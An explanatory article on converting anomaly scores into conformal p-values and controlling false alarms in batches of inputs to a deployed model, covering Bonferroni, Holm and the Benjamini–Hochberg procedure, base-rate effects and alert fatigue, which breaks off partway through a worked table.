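# Controlling the false discovery rate when flagging anomalies in batches of inputs to a deployed model

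## How does an anomaly score become a p-value?

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out inputs that differ from an established pattern of normal ones. Organisations that run a machine-learning model, such as a bank with a fraud classifier, often use anomaly detection to screen the model's inputs. A separate program, the detector, scores the inputs in batches and flags the most unusual ones for people to investigate. Some of the flagged inputs turn out to be normal, and the time spent investigating them is wasted. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. Statistical methods can keep this rate below a level that the operator picks in advance, but they require p-values, so the detector's scores must first be converted.

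Here, an inlier is an input that comes from the same distribution as a reference collection of normal data, and an anomaly is any other input. These definitions don't depend on whether the input is harmful. For example, a polite message in a language missing from the reference data is an anomaly, while an insult of a kind that is common in the reference data is an inlier.

### Scores without an error rate

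The detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs. (Some papers and software use the opposite sign.) Isolation Forest, a widely used detector, bases its score on random splits of the data. According to the documentation of *IsolationForest* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the algorithm picks a random feature, splits the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so a low number of splits, averaged over many such random trees, marks an input as unusual.

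An anomaly score ranks the inputs but does not set a threshold for flagging them. A user of the library can enter an assumed share of outliers, and the software sets the threshold so that this share of the training data falls beyond it. If the user enters 10%, a tenth of the training data falls beyond the threshold, even if every training input was normal. The default threshold is a fixed constant. Neither option controls how often the detector will flag a new inlier.

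Other detectors' scores are no easier to interpret. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, ran several detectors on a simple data set, a large bell-shaped cluster of points with a thin scatter of outliers around it. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, has a typical inlier value of 1, but there was no gap between the inliers' scores and the outliers'. A score based on the angles between points ranged from 0 to over 80,000, with the outliers at the low end. Even with the same method, a score that indicates an outlier in one data set can be ordinary in another. An operator who sets a cut-off by eye will usually find out its false-alarm rate only after deployment, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*.

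### What a p-value adds

A hypothesis test starts with a null hypothesis, a default explanation that the data may discredit. Here the null hypothesis is that the input is an inlier. The p-value is roughly the probability that an inlier would score at least as high as this input did. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

P-values must be valid, meaning that for every threshold t between 0 and 1, an inlier's p-value is at or below t with probability at most t. If an operator flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, each inlier therefore has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. A p-value of 0.035 does not mean that the input has a 3.5% chance of being normal, because that chance also depends on how common anomalies are in the traffic and how they tend to score, which the p-value does not account for.

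Power is the expected share of the anomalies in a batch that the operator's rule flags. A procedure can be valid but have low power, or have high power without being valid, because validity concerns only inliers and power concerns only anomalies.

### The split-conformal construction

If the operator knew the exact distribution of inlier scores, the p-value would be the proportion of that distribution at or above the input's score. The operator doesn't know it, because the distribution of normal inputs is unknown and the detector may be a black box. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) studies a method that uses a sample of real inlier scores instead. The procedure has four steps.

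1. Divide the normal data at random into two parts, and train the detector on the first part only.
2. Freeze the detector and use it to score the second part. These n held-out inputs are the calibration set.
3. Score the new input with the same frozen detector.
4. Count the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new score, add one, and divide by n + 1.

As a formula:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ the input's score) / (n + 1)

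If a calibration set has n = 199 normal inputs and six of them score at least as high as the new input, then p = (1 + 6) / (199 + 1) = 7/200 = 0.035. An operator would flag this input at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.01. If 60 calibration scores had been at least as high, the p-value would have been 61/200 = 0.305, and the operator would not have flagged the input at either threshold.

For a single input, the procedure amounts to a cut-off on the original score. With 199 calibration scores and a threshold of 0.05, the operator flags any input that scores above the 190th smallest calibration score, because at most nine calibration scores can then be as high and p is at most 10/200. Unlike an ordinary cut-off, this one comes with an error rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that an operator with a detector already in service can skip the training step and calibrate with normal inputs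 that the detector has never trained on.

### Why the p-value is valid

The guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeable quantities must all have the same distribution but need not be independent. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. For screening, the assumption is that swapping a new inlier with any calibration input would leave the joint distribution of these inputs unchanged.

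Suppose that this holds, that the new input is an inlier, and, for now, that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 when it is pooled with the 199 calibration scores. The p-value is 0.035 or less exactly when the new score is among the seven highest. This happens with probability 7/200, or 0.035, as validity requires.

The same count works at any threshold. If it falls between two possible p-values, as 0.037 does, the probability is still 7/200, or 0.035, which is slightly below the threshold. Ties only make the procedure more cautious, because a calibration score equal to the new one counts as "at least as high" and raises the p-value.

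This argument does not depend on how the detector works. The ranks of exchangeable scores behave the same way whether the scores come from an Isolation Forest, a neural network or a hand-written rule. However, the detector must treat the calibration inputs and the new input alike, which is the reason for the split in step 1. A detector trained on the calibration inputs would tend to give them low scores. A new inlier would then look odd by comparison, and false alarms would exceed the stated rate.

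The assumption can also fail for reasons unrelated to training. For example, if the calibration inputs date from March and the traffic from October, a new inlier may not be interchangeable with them. Even when the assumption holds, the guaranteed probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so a team with an unlucky calibration set can see a false-alarm rate above the nominal one.

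### The added one and the smallest possible p-value

The formula adds one to the numerator and denominator because the ranking argument applies to n + 1 scores, including the new input's own, which counts as at least as high as itself. Without the extra one, the input in the worked case would get 6/199, or about 0.030. But an inlier has six or fewer calibration scores at or above its own with probability 7/200, or 0.035, so the uncorrected figure understates how often this happens by chance.

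The error is worst for the one inlier in 200 that outscores the entire calibration set. The uncorrected formula would give it a p-value of exactly zero, making it a false alarm at every threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates make the same point about permutation tests, the older family of methods that includes this construction. They say the correction is necessary for validity because, without it, a p-value of zero could occur under the null hypothesis.

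With the correction, every p-value is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), from 1/(n + 1) up to 1. An input gets the smallest value only if its score is strictly higher than every calibration score. With 199 calibration inputs, that value is 0.005. An input that scores slightly above the highest calibration score and one that scores a thousand times higher both get 0.005, because the p-value depends only on how the scores rank.

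Even when they are above the floor, p-values for rare scores are imprecise if the calibration set is small. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) quantifies this error for independent calibration inputs. If only 1% of all inliers would match or exceed an input's score, about two of 199 calibration inputs will do so, but it could easily be none or four. The paper's formulas give the p-value an average of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.007, so it is both too high on average and unreliable. With 1,999 calibration inputs, the average falls to about 0.0105 and the standard deviation to 0.002. The p-value's accuracy depends on the expected number of calibration scores in the relevant tail, which can be tiny for very rare scores even when the calibration set is large.

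If the supply of normal inputs is fixed, more calibration data means less training data. Some methods soften this trade-off by training the detector several times on different portions of the data, so that every normal input gets a score from a version that did not train on it. Hennhöfer and colleagues include several of these methods in their software, but caution that the guarantees differ between methods and are not equivalent to the exact guarantee for a single split. The software can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores, which allows p-values of any size but loses the finite-sample guarantee.

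### Validity without power

Calibration controls the false-alarm rate but does not improve a detector's ability to separate anomalies from normal inputs. A detector that assigned scores at random would still pass every test of validity described so far, because its p-values for inliers and its false-alarm rate would be correct. But at a threshold of 0.05, it would catch only about 5% of anomalies, the same rate at which it would flag inliers.

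*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives an example that shows both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. Angelopoulos and Bates took an existing model that rates the toxicity of text, calibrated it on non-toxic comments from a multilingual collection of Wikipedia discussion pages, and set the threshold to flag at most 10% of non-toxic comments. The system caught 70% of the toxic ones. The 10% limit came from the calibration and would have held for any toxicity model, given exchangeability. The 70% was an empirical result for this model on these comments, and a worse model would have caught fewer under the same limit.

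General measures of detector quality are an imperfect guide to power. The usual one, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that detectors with equal AUROC can differ in power by tens of percentage points when the flagging rule is strict. This is because AUROC averages over the whole range of scores, while power under a strict rule depends on how many anomalies score higher than nearly all the inliers.

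### Where the method came from

Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman introduced conformal anomaly detection in 2010, building on conformal prediction, a framework for giving the outputs of machine-learning models error guarantees. They were interested in surveillance, where human analysts cannot watch every track. Ships that stop unexpectedly or leave their usual routes, for example, may be smuggling, drifting towards a collision or under attack by pirates. *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2012) describes a version with no separate calibration set. Each time a new track arrives, the algorithm scores every track, old and new, against all the others, and ranks the new one among them. If normal tracks are independent draws from one distribution, the long-run share of them that trigger alarms stays close to the chosen threshold. *Inductive conformal anomaly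 detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) later presented the split version, in which the detector trains only once.

That work treated each alarm separately. Bates and colleagues studied the case where an operator tests many inputs against one calibration set. A threshold that is safe for a single input can then produce many false alarms, and the shared calibration scores make the p-values dependent on one another.

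## Why do p-values obtained together need a correction, and what does a strict one cost?

An operator who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less accepts up to a 5% chance of a false alarm on each inlier. In a batch of 10,000 inliers, this can mean 500 false alarms on average. Even with only 100 inliers, if their p-values are independent and each has the full 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

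Conformal p-values are slightly dependent because they share a calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, all the p-values come out smaller. Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of two inliers have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs. For 199 calibration inputs, that is about 0.005. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that, for independent inputs, sharing a calibration set can only lower the chance of at least one false alarm, and that the difference vanishes as the calibration set grows. With 199 calibration inputs, the chance falls from 99.4% to 98.4%.

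### Why valid p-values can still mislead

The p-values in these batches are all valid, but the guarantee this provides applies to an inlier chosen before looking at the p-values. An operator screening a batch looks at all of them and picks out the smallest. The smallest of many p-values will usually be small even if every input is normal.

With 199 calibration inputs, for example, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005. For one input chosen in advance, that would be fairly strong evidence of an anomaly. But in a batch of 10,000 inputs with no anomalies, 50 inputs will get that p-value on average.

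Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms, but Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that a lower threshold also misses more genuine anomalies, so it matters how low the threshold has to go.

### The family-wise error rate and the Bonferroni correction

The oldest approach limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in the batch. If an operator screens one batch a day and holds this rate at 5%, false alarms will occur on at most about 18 days a year on average.

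The limit applies to each batch separately, so splitting the traffic into smaller batches does not avoid the problem. An operator who splits 10,000 daily inputs into 100 batches, each with a 5% family-wise error rate, can have false alarms in an average of five batches a day.

The Bonferroni correction achieves the limit by dividing the threshold by the number of inputs. The operator flags an input only if its p-value is at most α/m, where α is the chosen family-wise error rate and m is the batch size. The proof uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the batch contains m0 inliers, then

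P(at least one false alarm) ≤ m0 × α/m ≤ α

The first step adds up the inliers' individual false-alarm probabilities, each of which is at most α/m because the p-values are valid. The second step holds because there cannot be more inliers than inputs. The argument doesn't require the p-values to be independent, so it holds even though they share a calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits Vladimir Vovk with proposing this correction for conformal methods in 2013.

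In practice, the union bound loses little by ignoring the possibility that several false alarms occur in the same batch. For 100 independent inliers and α = 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005 and the actual family-wise error rate is 4.88%. The Šidák correction, which uses the exact formula for independent tests, raises the threshold only to 0.000513. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a conformal method with one common threshold cannot do much better than the union bound when the calibration set is large.

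### Holm's refinement

Bonferroni treats every input as a possible inlier, even after the operator has flagged some of them. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxed the threshold after each flag:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than α/m, flag nothing and stop.
3. Otherwise, flag that input and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on.
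4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The University of Dundee's lecture slides *Multiple test corrections* give an example with five p-values: 0.003, 0.005, 0.012, 0.04 and 0.058. With α = 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the first two pass. Holm's thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the third p-value also passes. The procedure stops at the fourth because 0.04 is above 0.025.

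The family-wise error rate stays at or below α despite the looser thresholds. Every input flagged before the first flagged inlier is an anomaly, and there are only m − m0 anomalies, so the threshold at that inlier's step is at most α/m0. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the m0 inliers to have a p-value of α/m0 or less. The probability of this is at most m0 × α/m0 = α by the union bound. The argument holds for any mixture of inliers and anomalies and any dependence between the p-values.

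Holm's method flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. But the gain is tiny when anomalies are rare. In a batch of 10,000 inputs with 50 anomalies, flagging all 50 would raise the threshold only from 0.000005 to 0.000005025.

Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value and works down until one meets its threshold. It then flags that input and all those earlier in the sorted list. If the largest p-value in the Dundee example were 0.05 instead of 0.058, Hochberg's procedure would flag all five inputs, while Holm's would still flag only three. Unlike Holm's, Hochberg's procedure does not control the family-wise error rate under every kind of dependence between p-values. Biscio, Mazoyer and Vejling (2025) proved in *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns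 with FDR or FWER control* that it does so for conformal p-values that share a calibration set.

### The cost in missed anomalies

A strict correction makes a detector miss more anomalies, which is easiest to see when the score distributions are known. Suppose that inlier scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that anomaly scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The detector stays the same, and α is fixed at 0.05. As the batch grows, the Bonferroni threshold for p-values shrinks, so an input needs a higher score to be flagged.

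| Batch size m | Threshold α/m | Score needed for a flag | Chance of flagging an anomaly | Fewest calibration inputs that allow any flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.91 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.58 | 0.66 | 199 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.29 | 0.39 | 1,999 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.89 | 0.19 | 19,999 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 4.42 | 0.08 | 199,999 |

The required score rises slowly with batch size, but for a batch of 100 it is already above anomalies' average score of 3, so most anomalies fall below it. To restore the 0.91 chance of flagging an anomaly at m = 10,000, the detector would have to give anomalies an average score of about 5.8.

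If 50 of the 10,000 inputs are anomalies, an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 flags about 46 of them, but it also flags nearly 500 normal inputs. The Bonferroni correction almost always avoids false alarms but catches only about four of the anomalies.

The Dundee slides show a similar trade-off in 1,000 tests, 30 of which had a real effect. Without correction, a threshold of 0.05 found all 30 effects and produced 56 false positives. Bonferroni eliminated the false positives but missed 26 of the 30 effects, and Holm's method missed the same number. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value*, a 2023 review, notes that missed effects increase sharply with the number of tests. Genomics and brain imaging can involve hundreds of thousands of tests, and critics consider family-wise control too conservative for that many.

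### The floor under conformal p-values

The last column of the table concerns a problem specific to conformal p-values, which cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1) with n calibration inputs. Bonferroni flags an input only if its p-value is at most α/m, so the operator cannot flag anything unless n + 1 is at least m/α. For a batch of m = 10,000 inputs and α = 0.05, this requires at least 199,999 calibration inputs.

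With too few calibration inputs, the correction can never flag an input, however extreme. If the operator has 9,999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is 20 times the threshold. Even if the detector separated anomalies from inliers perfectly, the operator would catch none. Holm's method does not help, because its first step uses the same threshold.

Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that reaching the minimum calibration size only makes a flag possible. With exactly 199,999 calibration inputs, an anomaly must outscore all of them to be flagged. In the normal-distribution example, the probability of this is about 0.07, slightly below the 0.08 when the distributions are known.

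A strict correction can require far more reference data than is available. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) describes a search for faint galaxies that involved about 3.3 million tests and a reference sample of about the same size. A Bonferroni correction at α = 0.05 would have needed a reference sample of about 66 million.

Randomisation can remove the floor. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, analyse a version in which an input that outscores the entire calibration set gets a p-value drawn at random between 0 and 1/(n + 1). This p-value is still valid, and it allows some flags where the ordinary p-value allows none. But with 9,999 calibration inputs and a threshold of 0.000005, even the most extreme anomaly has only a 5% chance of a low enough draw. Two equally extreme anomalies can also get different decisions by chance.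 Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest draws to the highest scores, which might seem fairer, can make the p-values invalid. They conclude that randomisation is not a general substitute for more calibration data.

### When a strict correction is still right

Family-wise control suits cases where a single false alarm does serious damage. Suppose any alarm automatically shuts down the deployed model. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, a batch of 10,000 normal inputs would almost certainly trigger a shutdown. With a Bonferroni correction at α = 0.05, at most one batch in 20 would trigger one by mistake.

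With daily batches, that could still mean 18 mistaken shutdowns a year, so the operator may want a smaller α. An α of 0.001 would reduce the average to at most one mistaken shutdown every 1,000 days, but the correction could then flag nothing without nearly 10 million calibration inputs.

Lecture notes from Johns Hopkins recommend family-wise control when the goal is to avoid even one false positive, and mention its use in genome-wide association studies, which search the genome for variants linked to a trait. The correction is also practical when batches are small. With ten inputs per batch, the anomalies in the table still have a 0.66 chance of being caught if the score distributions are known, and 199 calibration inputs are enough to make a flag possible.

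Most screening systems send their alarms to people, who can dismiss a false one with modest effort, so an operator may prefer catching 40 anomalies with two false alarms to catching four with none. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that family-wise control has faults as a general approach to multiple testing, and proposed limiting the expected share of alarms that are false instead.

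## How is the effort wasted on false alarms measured?

In a single batch, the share of alarms that are false is the false discovery proportion (FDP). If an operator flags R inputs and V of them are inliers, then

FDP = V / max(R, 1)

The maximum in the denominator matters only when the operator flags nothing. It then makes the FDP zero instead of 0/0. With 40 true alarms and two false ones, the FDP is 2/42, or about 4.8%.

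The FDP varies by chance from batch to batch, and the operator does not know it when the alarms go off because nobody has checked them yet. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, an average over the calibration sets and batches that could have occurred. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) and similar methods keep this average at or below a chosen level α, but the FDP of a particular batch can be higher.

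Hennhöfer and colleagues informally describe the FDR as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a system flags financial transactions as possible fraud, and someone may have to review each flagged transaction and perhaps contact the customer. If the FDP is 10%, one in ten of these reviews is of an ordinary transaction.

Machine-learning engineers more often report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. When there is at least one alarm, precision is one minus the false discovery proportion. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) describes FDR control as a way to target a lower bound on precision without labelled anomalies.

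### Why a low false-alarm rate can still mean mostly false alarms

The per-input false-alarm rate is the probability that a given inlier triggers an alarm. It is a poor measure of the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how many anomalies there are.

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 inputs are anomalies and a detector flags 1% of inliers and 90% of anomalies. On average, it raises 99.5 false alarms (1% of 9,950) and 45 true ones (90% of 50). About 69% of the 144.5 alarms are therefore false, even though the detector classifies 99% of inliers correctly.

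In general, if π is the prevalence of anomalies, d is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and f is the per-input false-alarm rate, then

false share of alarms ≈ (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πd]

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on prevalence:

| Anomalies per 10,000 inputs | Expected false alarms | Expected true alarms | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 900 | 9% |
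| 100 | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| 50 | 99.5 | 45 | 69% |
| 10 | 99.9 | 9 | 92% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 99% |

Catching more anomalies barely lowers the share of alarms that are false. Even if a detector caught all 50 anomalies, 67% of its alarms would be false. To bring that share down to 10% while catching 45 anomalies, the operator must limit false alarms to five, which means lowering the per-input false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%.

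Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with formalising the problem for computer security, where attacks are a tiny fraction of the traffic.

Papers also use similar terms for different rates. Ndichu and colleagues define the false positive rate as a share of benign items, but *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) defines the false alarm rate as a share of all alarms. The detector above has a rate of 1% by the first definition and 69% by the second.

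### Averaged and pooled shares

Suppose an operator raises one alarm on Monday, which is false, and 99 alarms on Tuesday, which are all true. The FDP is 100% on Monday and 0% on Tuesday, so the daily average is 50%. But only one of the 100 alarms is false, so the pooled share of false alarms is 1%.

The FDR corresponds to the first calculation, because it gives every batch equal weight however many alarms the batch contains. The pooled share corresponds to the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR), which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) defines both, with an optional constant added to the denominator of the mFDR. The formula in the previous section is a ratio of expected counts, so it gives the mFDR rather than the FDR. The two rates are usually close when every batch produces many alarms.

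A manager who wants to know how much of a year's work went to false alarms needs the share of false alarms among all the year's alarms, pooled together. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) proves that, for the detectors it studies, the FDP of a series converges to the mFDR of its shorter stretches as the series grows, not to their average FDP.

The pooled share can also be much higher than the average. If nine batches each produce one true alarm and the tenth produces 100 false ones, the average FDP is 10%, but 92% of the alarms are false. Keeping the FDR at 10% in every batch therefore does not guarantee that 90% of the year's alarms will be true.

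### Batches without anomalies and rules that flag nothing

In a batch with no anomalies, every alarm is false, so the FDP is 1 if the operator flags anything and 0 otherwise. Its expected value, the FDR, is then the probability of at least one false alarm, which is the family-wise error rate. When a batch contains anomalies, the FDR can be lower than the family-wise error rate because true alarms reduce the fraction of alarms that are false.

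This matters to teams whose batches are mostly clean. Suppose that 95 of 100 batches contain no anomalies and α is 10%. A procedure that uses the full 10% will raise false alarms in 9.5 of the clean batches on average. Even if each of the other five batches yields one true alarm and no false ones, about two thirds of all alarms will be false. The average FDP is still only 9.5%, which is below α, though the team may feel that the procedure has failed.

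The false discovery rate is the average share of a batch's alarms that are false, counting batches with no alarms as zero. If the average covered only batches with at least one alarm, no procedure could guarantee a low rate, because every alarm in a batch made up entirely of inliers is false.

Under that convention, a rule that never flags anything controls the FDR at every level, as Hennhöfer and Preisach note, so a low FDR is meaningless without the power. Power alone is also not enough, because an operator who flags all 10,000 inputs catches every anomaly at an FDP of 99.5%.

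### Measuring both rates on labelled data

If researchers know which test inputs are anomalies, they can calculate the FDP and the share of anomalies caught. They hide the labels from the procedure, let it flag inputs, and compare its alarms with the labels.

Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate this on the Shuttle data set, a public benchmark of space shuttle data. They trained an Isolation Forest, set aside 1,000 normal inputs for calibration, and applied BH to the test inputs with α = 0.20. Their software computed an FDR of 0.18 and a power of 0.99, meaning that about 18 of every 100 alarms were false and the procedure missed about one anomaly in 100.

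These figures come from a single run, so the 0.18 is an FDP, not an FDR. One run with an FDP of 0.18, or even 0.23, can't show whether the FDR is at most 0.20. To estimate the FDR, researchers repeat the experiment with fresh random samples and average the FDPs, as Hennhöfer and colleagues do over 50 trials in another experiment. If the FDP had a standard deviation of 0.10 between independent trials, the average of 50 would have a standard error of about 0.014.

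### Estimating the FDR after deployment

A team running a deployed model has no labels in advance, but its investigators produce them for the inputs it flags. If they check every alarm, the team can calculate each batch's false discovery proportion, counting batches with no alarms as zero, and average the results to estimate the false discovery rate. Dividing the total number of false alarms by the total number of alarms across all batches gives the pooled share instead.

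If there are too many alarms to check, the team should investigate a random sample. Checking the highest scores first would probably understate the false share, because those alarms are the most likely to be true. The sample also has to be fairly large. If 18 of 100 randomly chosen alarms are false, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled share runs from about 11% to 27%, and it should be wider if false alarms come in clusters.

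Deciding which alarms count as false is harder. Under the statistical guarantee, an alarm is false if the flagged input is an inlier, but investigators usually record whether the input was harmful. If a team counts alarms on unusual but harmless inputs as false, its measured share of false alarms can be far above α even when the procedure works correctly.

Data from security and medicine suggest that the gap can be large. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the alert correctly matched a security rule but the event had a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic likewise found that security staff attributed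 most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* applies two standards to the same alarms in a children's hospital. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms correctly reported the patient's condition, but only 12.9% required action. By the first standard, 24% of these alarms were false; by the second, 87% were.

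Investigators also make mistakes, whether they are people or language models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model on 114 security alerts, of which 49 (43%) were false. The model dismissed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also dismissed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which it was shown evidence of a real attack. A team that trusted these verdicts would have estimated that at least 57% of the alerts were false.

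Investigating alarms does not show which anomalies the detector missed, and Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that a team cannot directly observe the detector's power at deployment. Checking a random sample of unflagged inputs is inefficient when anomalies are rare. In the example with 50 anomalies, the detector misses five among about 9,855 unflagged inputs, so a sample of 500 would contain 0.25 of them on average. The team could instead plant known anomalies in the traffic, but this measures power only for the kinds it plants.

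Other evidence sometimes reveals attacks that the alerts missed. Yang and colleagues compared the alerts with forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the same period and found that the network alerts could not have detected four of them. This count excludes attacks that nobody discovered.

### Unequal costs

The FDR matches the share of wasted effort only if true and false alarms take equally long to investigate. Suppose that two of ten alarms are false, so the FDP is 20%. If investigators need five minutes to dismiss a false alarm and two hours to confirm a true one, false alarms take up 1% of their time. If they need four hours to rule out a false alarm and 30 minutes to confirm a true one, false alarms take up 67%.

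The effort needed to investigate an alarm varies widely in practice. At the supercomputing centre, investigations after successful attacks took 53 days on average, but much of that work was responding to the attack. A fair comparison would count only the time needed to decide whether an alarm is real.

A weighted version of the FDR can account for these differences by replacing the number of alarms with the total time needed to investigate them, so that a four-hour false alarm counts 48 times as much as a five-minute one. This requires a time estimate for each input and a procedure designed for the weighted rate. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) instead uses weights to prioritize important inputs, such as high-risk patients. Its method keeps an error guarantee as long as the user's weights add up to no more than the batch size.

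The FDR is also a proportion, so it doesn't limit the total workload. An FDP of 20% can mean two false alarms out of ten alarms or 2,000 out of 10,000. The supercomputing centre had nine security staff and received at least 24,000 alerts a day. Checking 24,000 alerts by hand at 15 seconds each would take 100 hours.

The most serious omission from the false discovery proportion (FDP) is the cost of missed anomalies. Consider two rules for a batch with 50 anomalies. The first flags 10 anomalies and no inliers, so its FDP is zero. The second flags 45 anomalies and 5 inliers, so its FDP is 10%. But if a false alarm costs $50 and a missed anomaly costs $10,000, the first rule's errors cost $400,000 and the second's cost $50,250.

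The language-model filter shows the same problem. It reduced the false share of the alerts that reached analysts from 43% to between 8% and 15%, a large improvement by this measure. But it also removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue, and *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* calls dismissing an attack the most expensive error in security.

### Alert fatigue

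False alarms may also make people worse at handling true ones, an effect known as alert fatigue or alarm fatigue. If so, measuring only the wasted time underestimates the harm.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reports an experiment in which 51 participants, recruited largely from a university, judged simulated security alarms. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the alarms were. The median participant in each group recognised about 85% of the true alarms. The second group took 40% longer, and its median precision was 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the first group.

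The drop in precision is weak evidence of fatigue, because fewer of the second group's alarms were true, which lowers precision even if error rates stay the same. On average, the first group caught 78% of true alarms and wrongly escalated roughly 20% of false ones. At those error rates, the second group would have had a precision of about 0.39, and its actual average was 0.42. The extra time is better evidence of a change in behaviour, although false alarms may just take longer to judge. The session also lasted only an hour, which is short for a study of fatigue.

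Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in hospital intensive care. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 88.8% were false.

In the children's hospital study, researchers filmed 36 nurses and timed how long they took to reach a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

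| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Nurses responded more slowly after more non-actionable alarms, but the study was too small to adjust for workload or the severity of illness. On the ward, the observed median response was slightly faster in the highest category of non-actionable alarms than in the lowest, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes in the highest category, compared with at least 18 minutes in the lowest.

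Neither study shows which α an operator should choose. The security experiment compared false-alarm shares of 50% and 86%, both far above the usual targets, so it doesn't show whether investigators would work better at 5% than at 20%. The hospital study related delays to the number of non-actionable alarms, which can be large even when their share is small.

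## How does the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure decide what to flag, and why is it valid here?

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) starts from the p-values of a whole batch. The operator chooses α, the false discovery rate to allow, and then follows four steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest p-value with αk/m. The threshold is α/m for the smallest p-value, 2α/m for the next, and α for the largest.
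3. Find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its threshold, flag nothing.

### A worked batch

Suppose that a batch has ten inputs, the calibration set has 199, and α is 0.10.

| Rank k | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Threshold αk/m | Meets its threshold? | Does BH flag it? |
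|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 0.035 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.035 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 16 | 0.085 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 6 | 61 | 0.31 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 89 | 0.45 | 0.07 | No | No |
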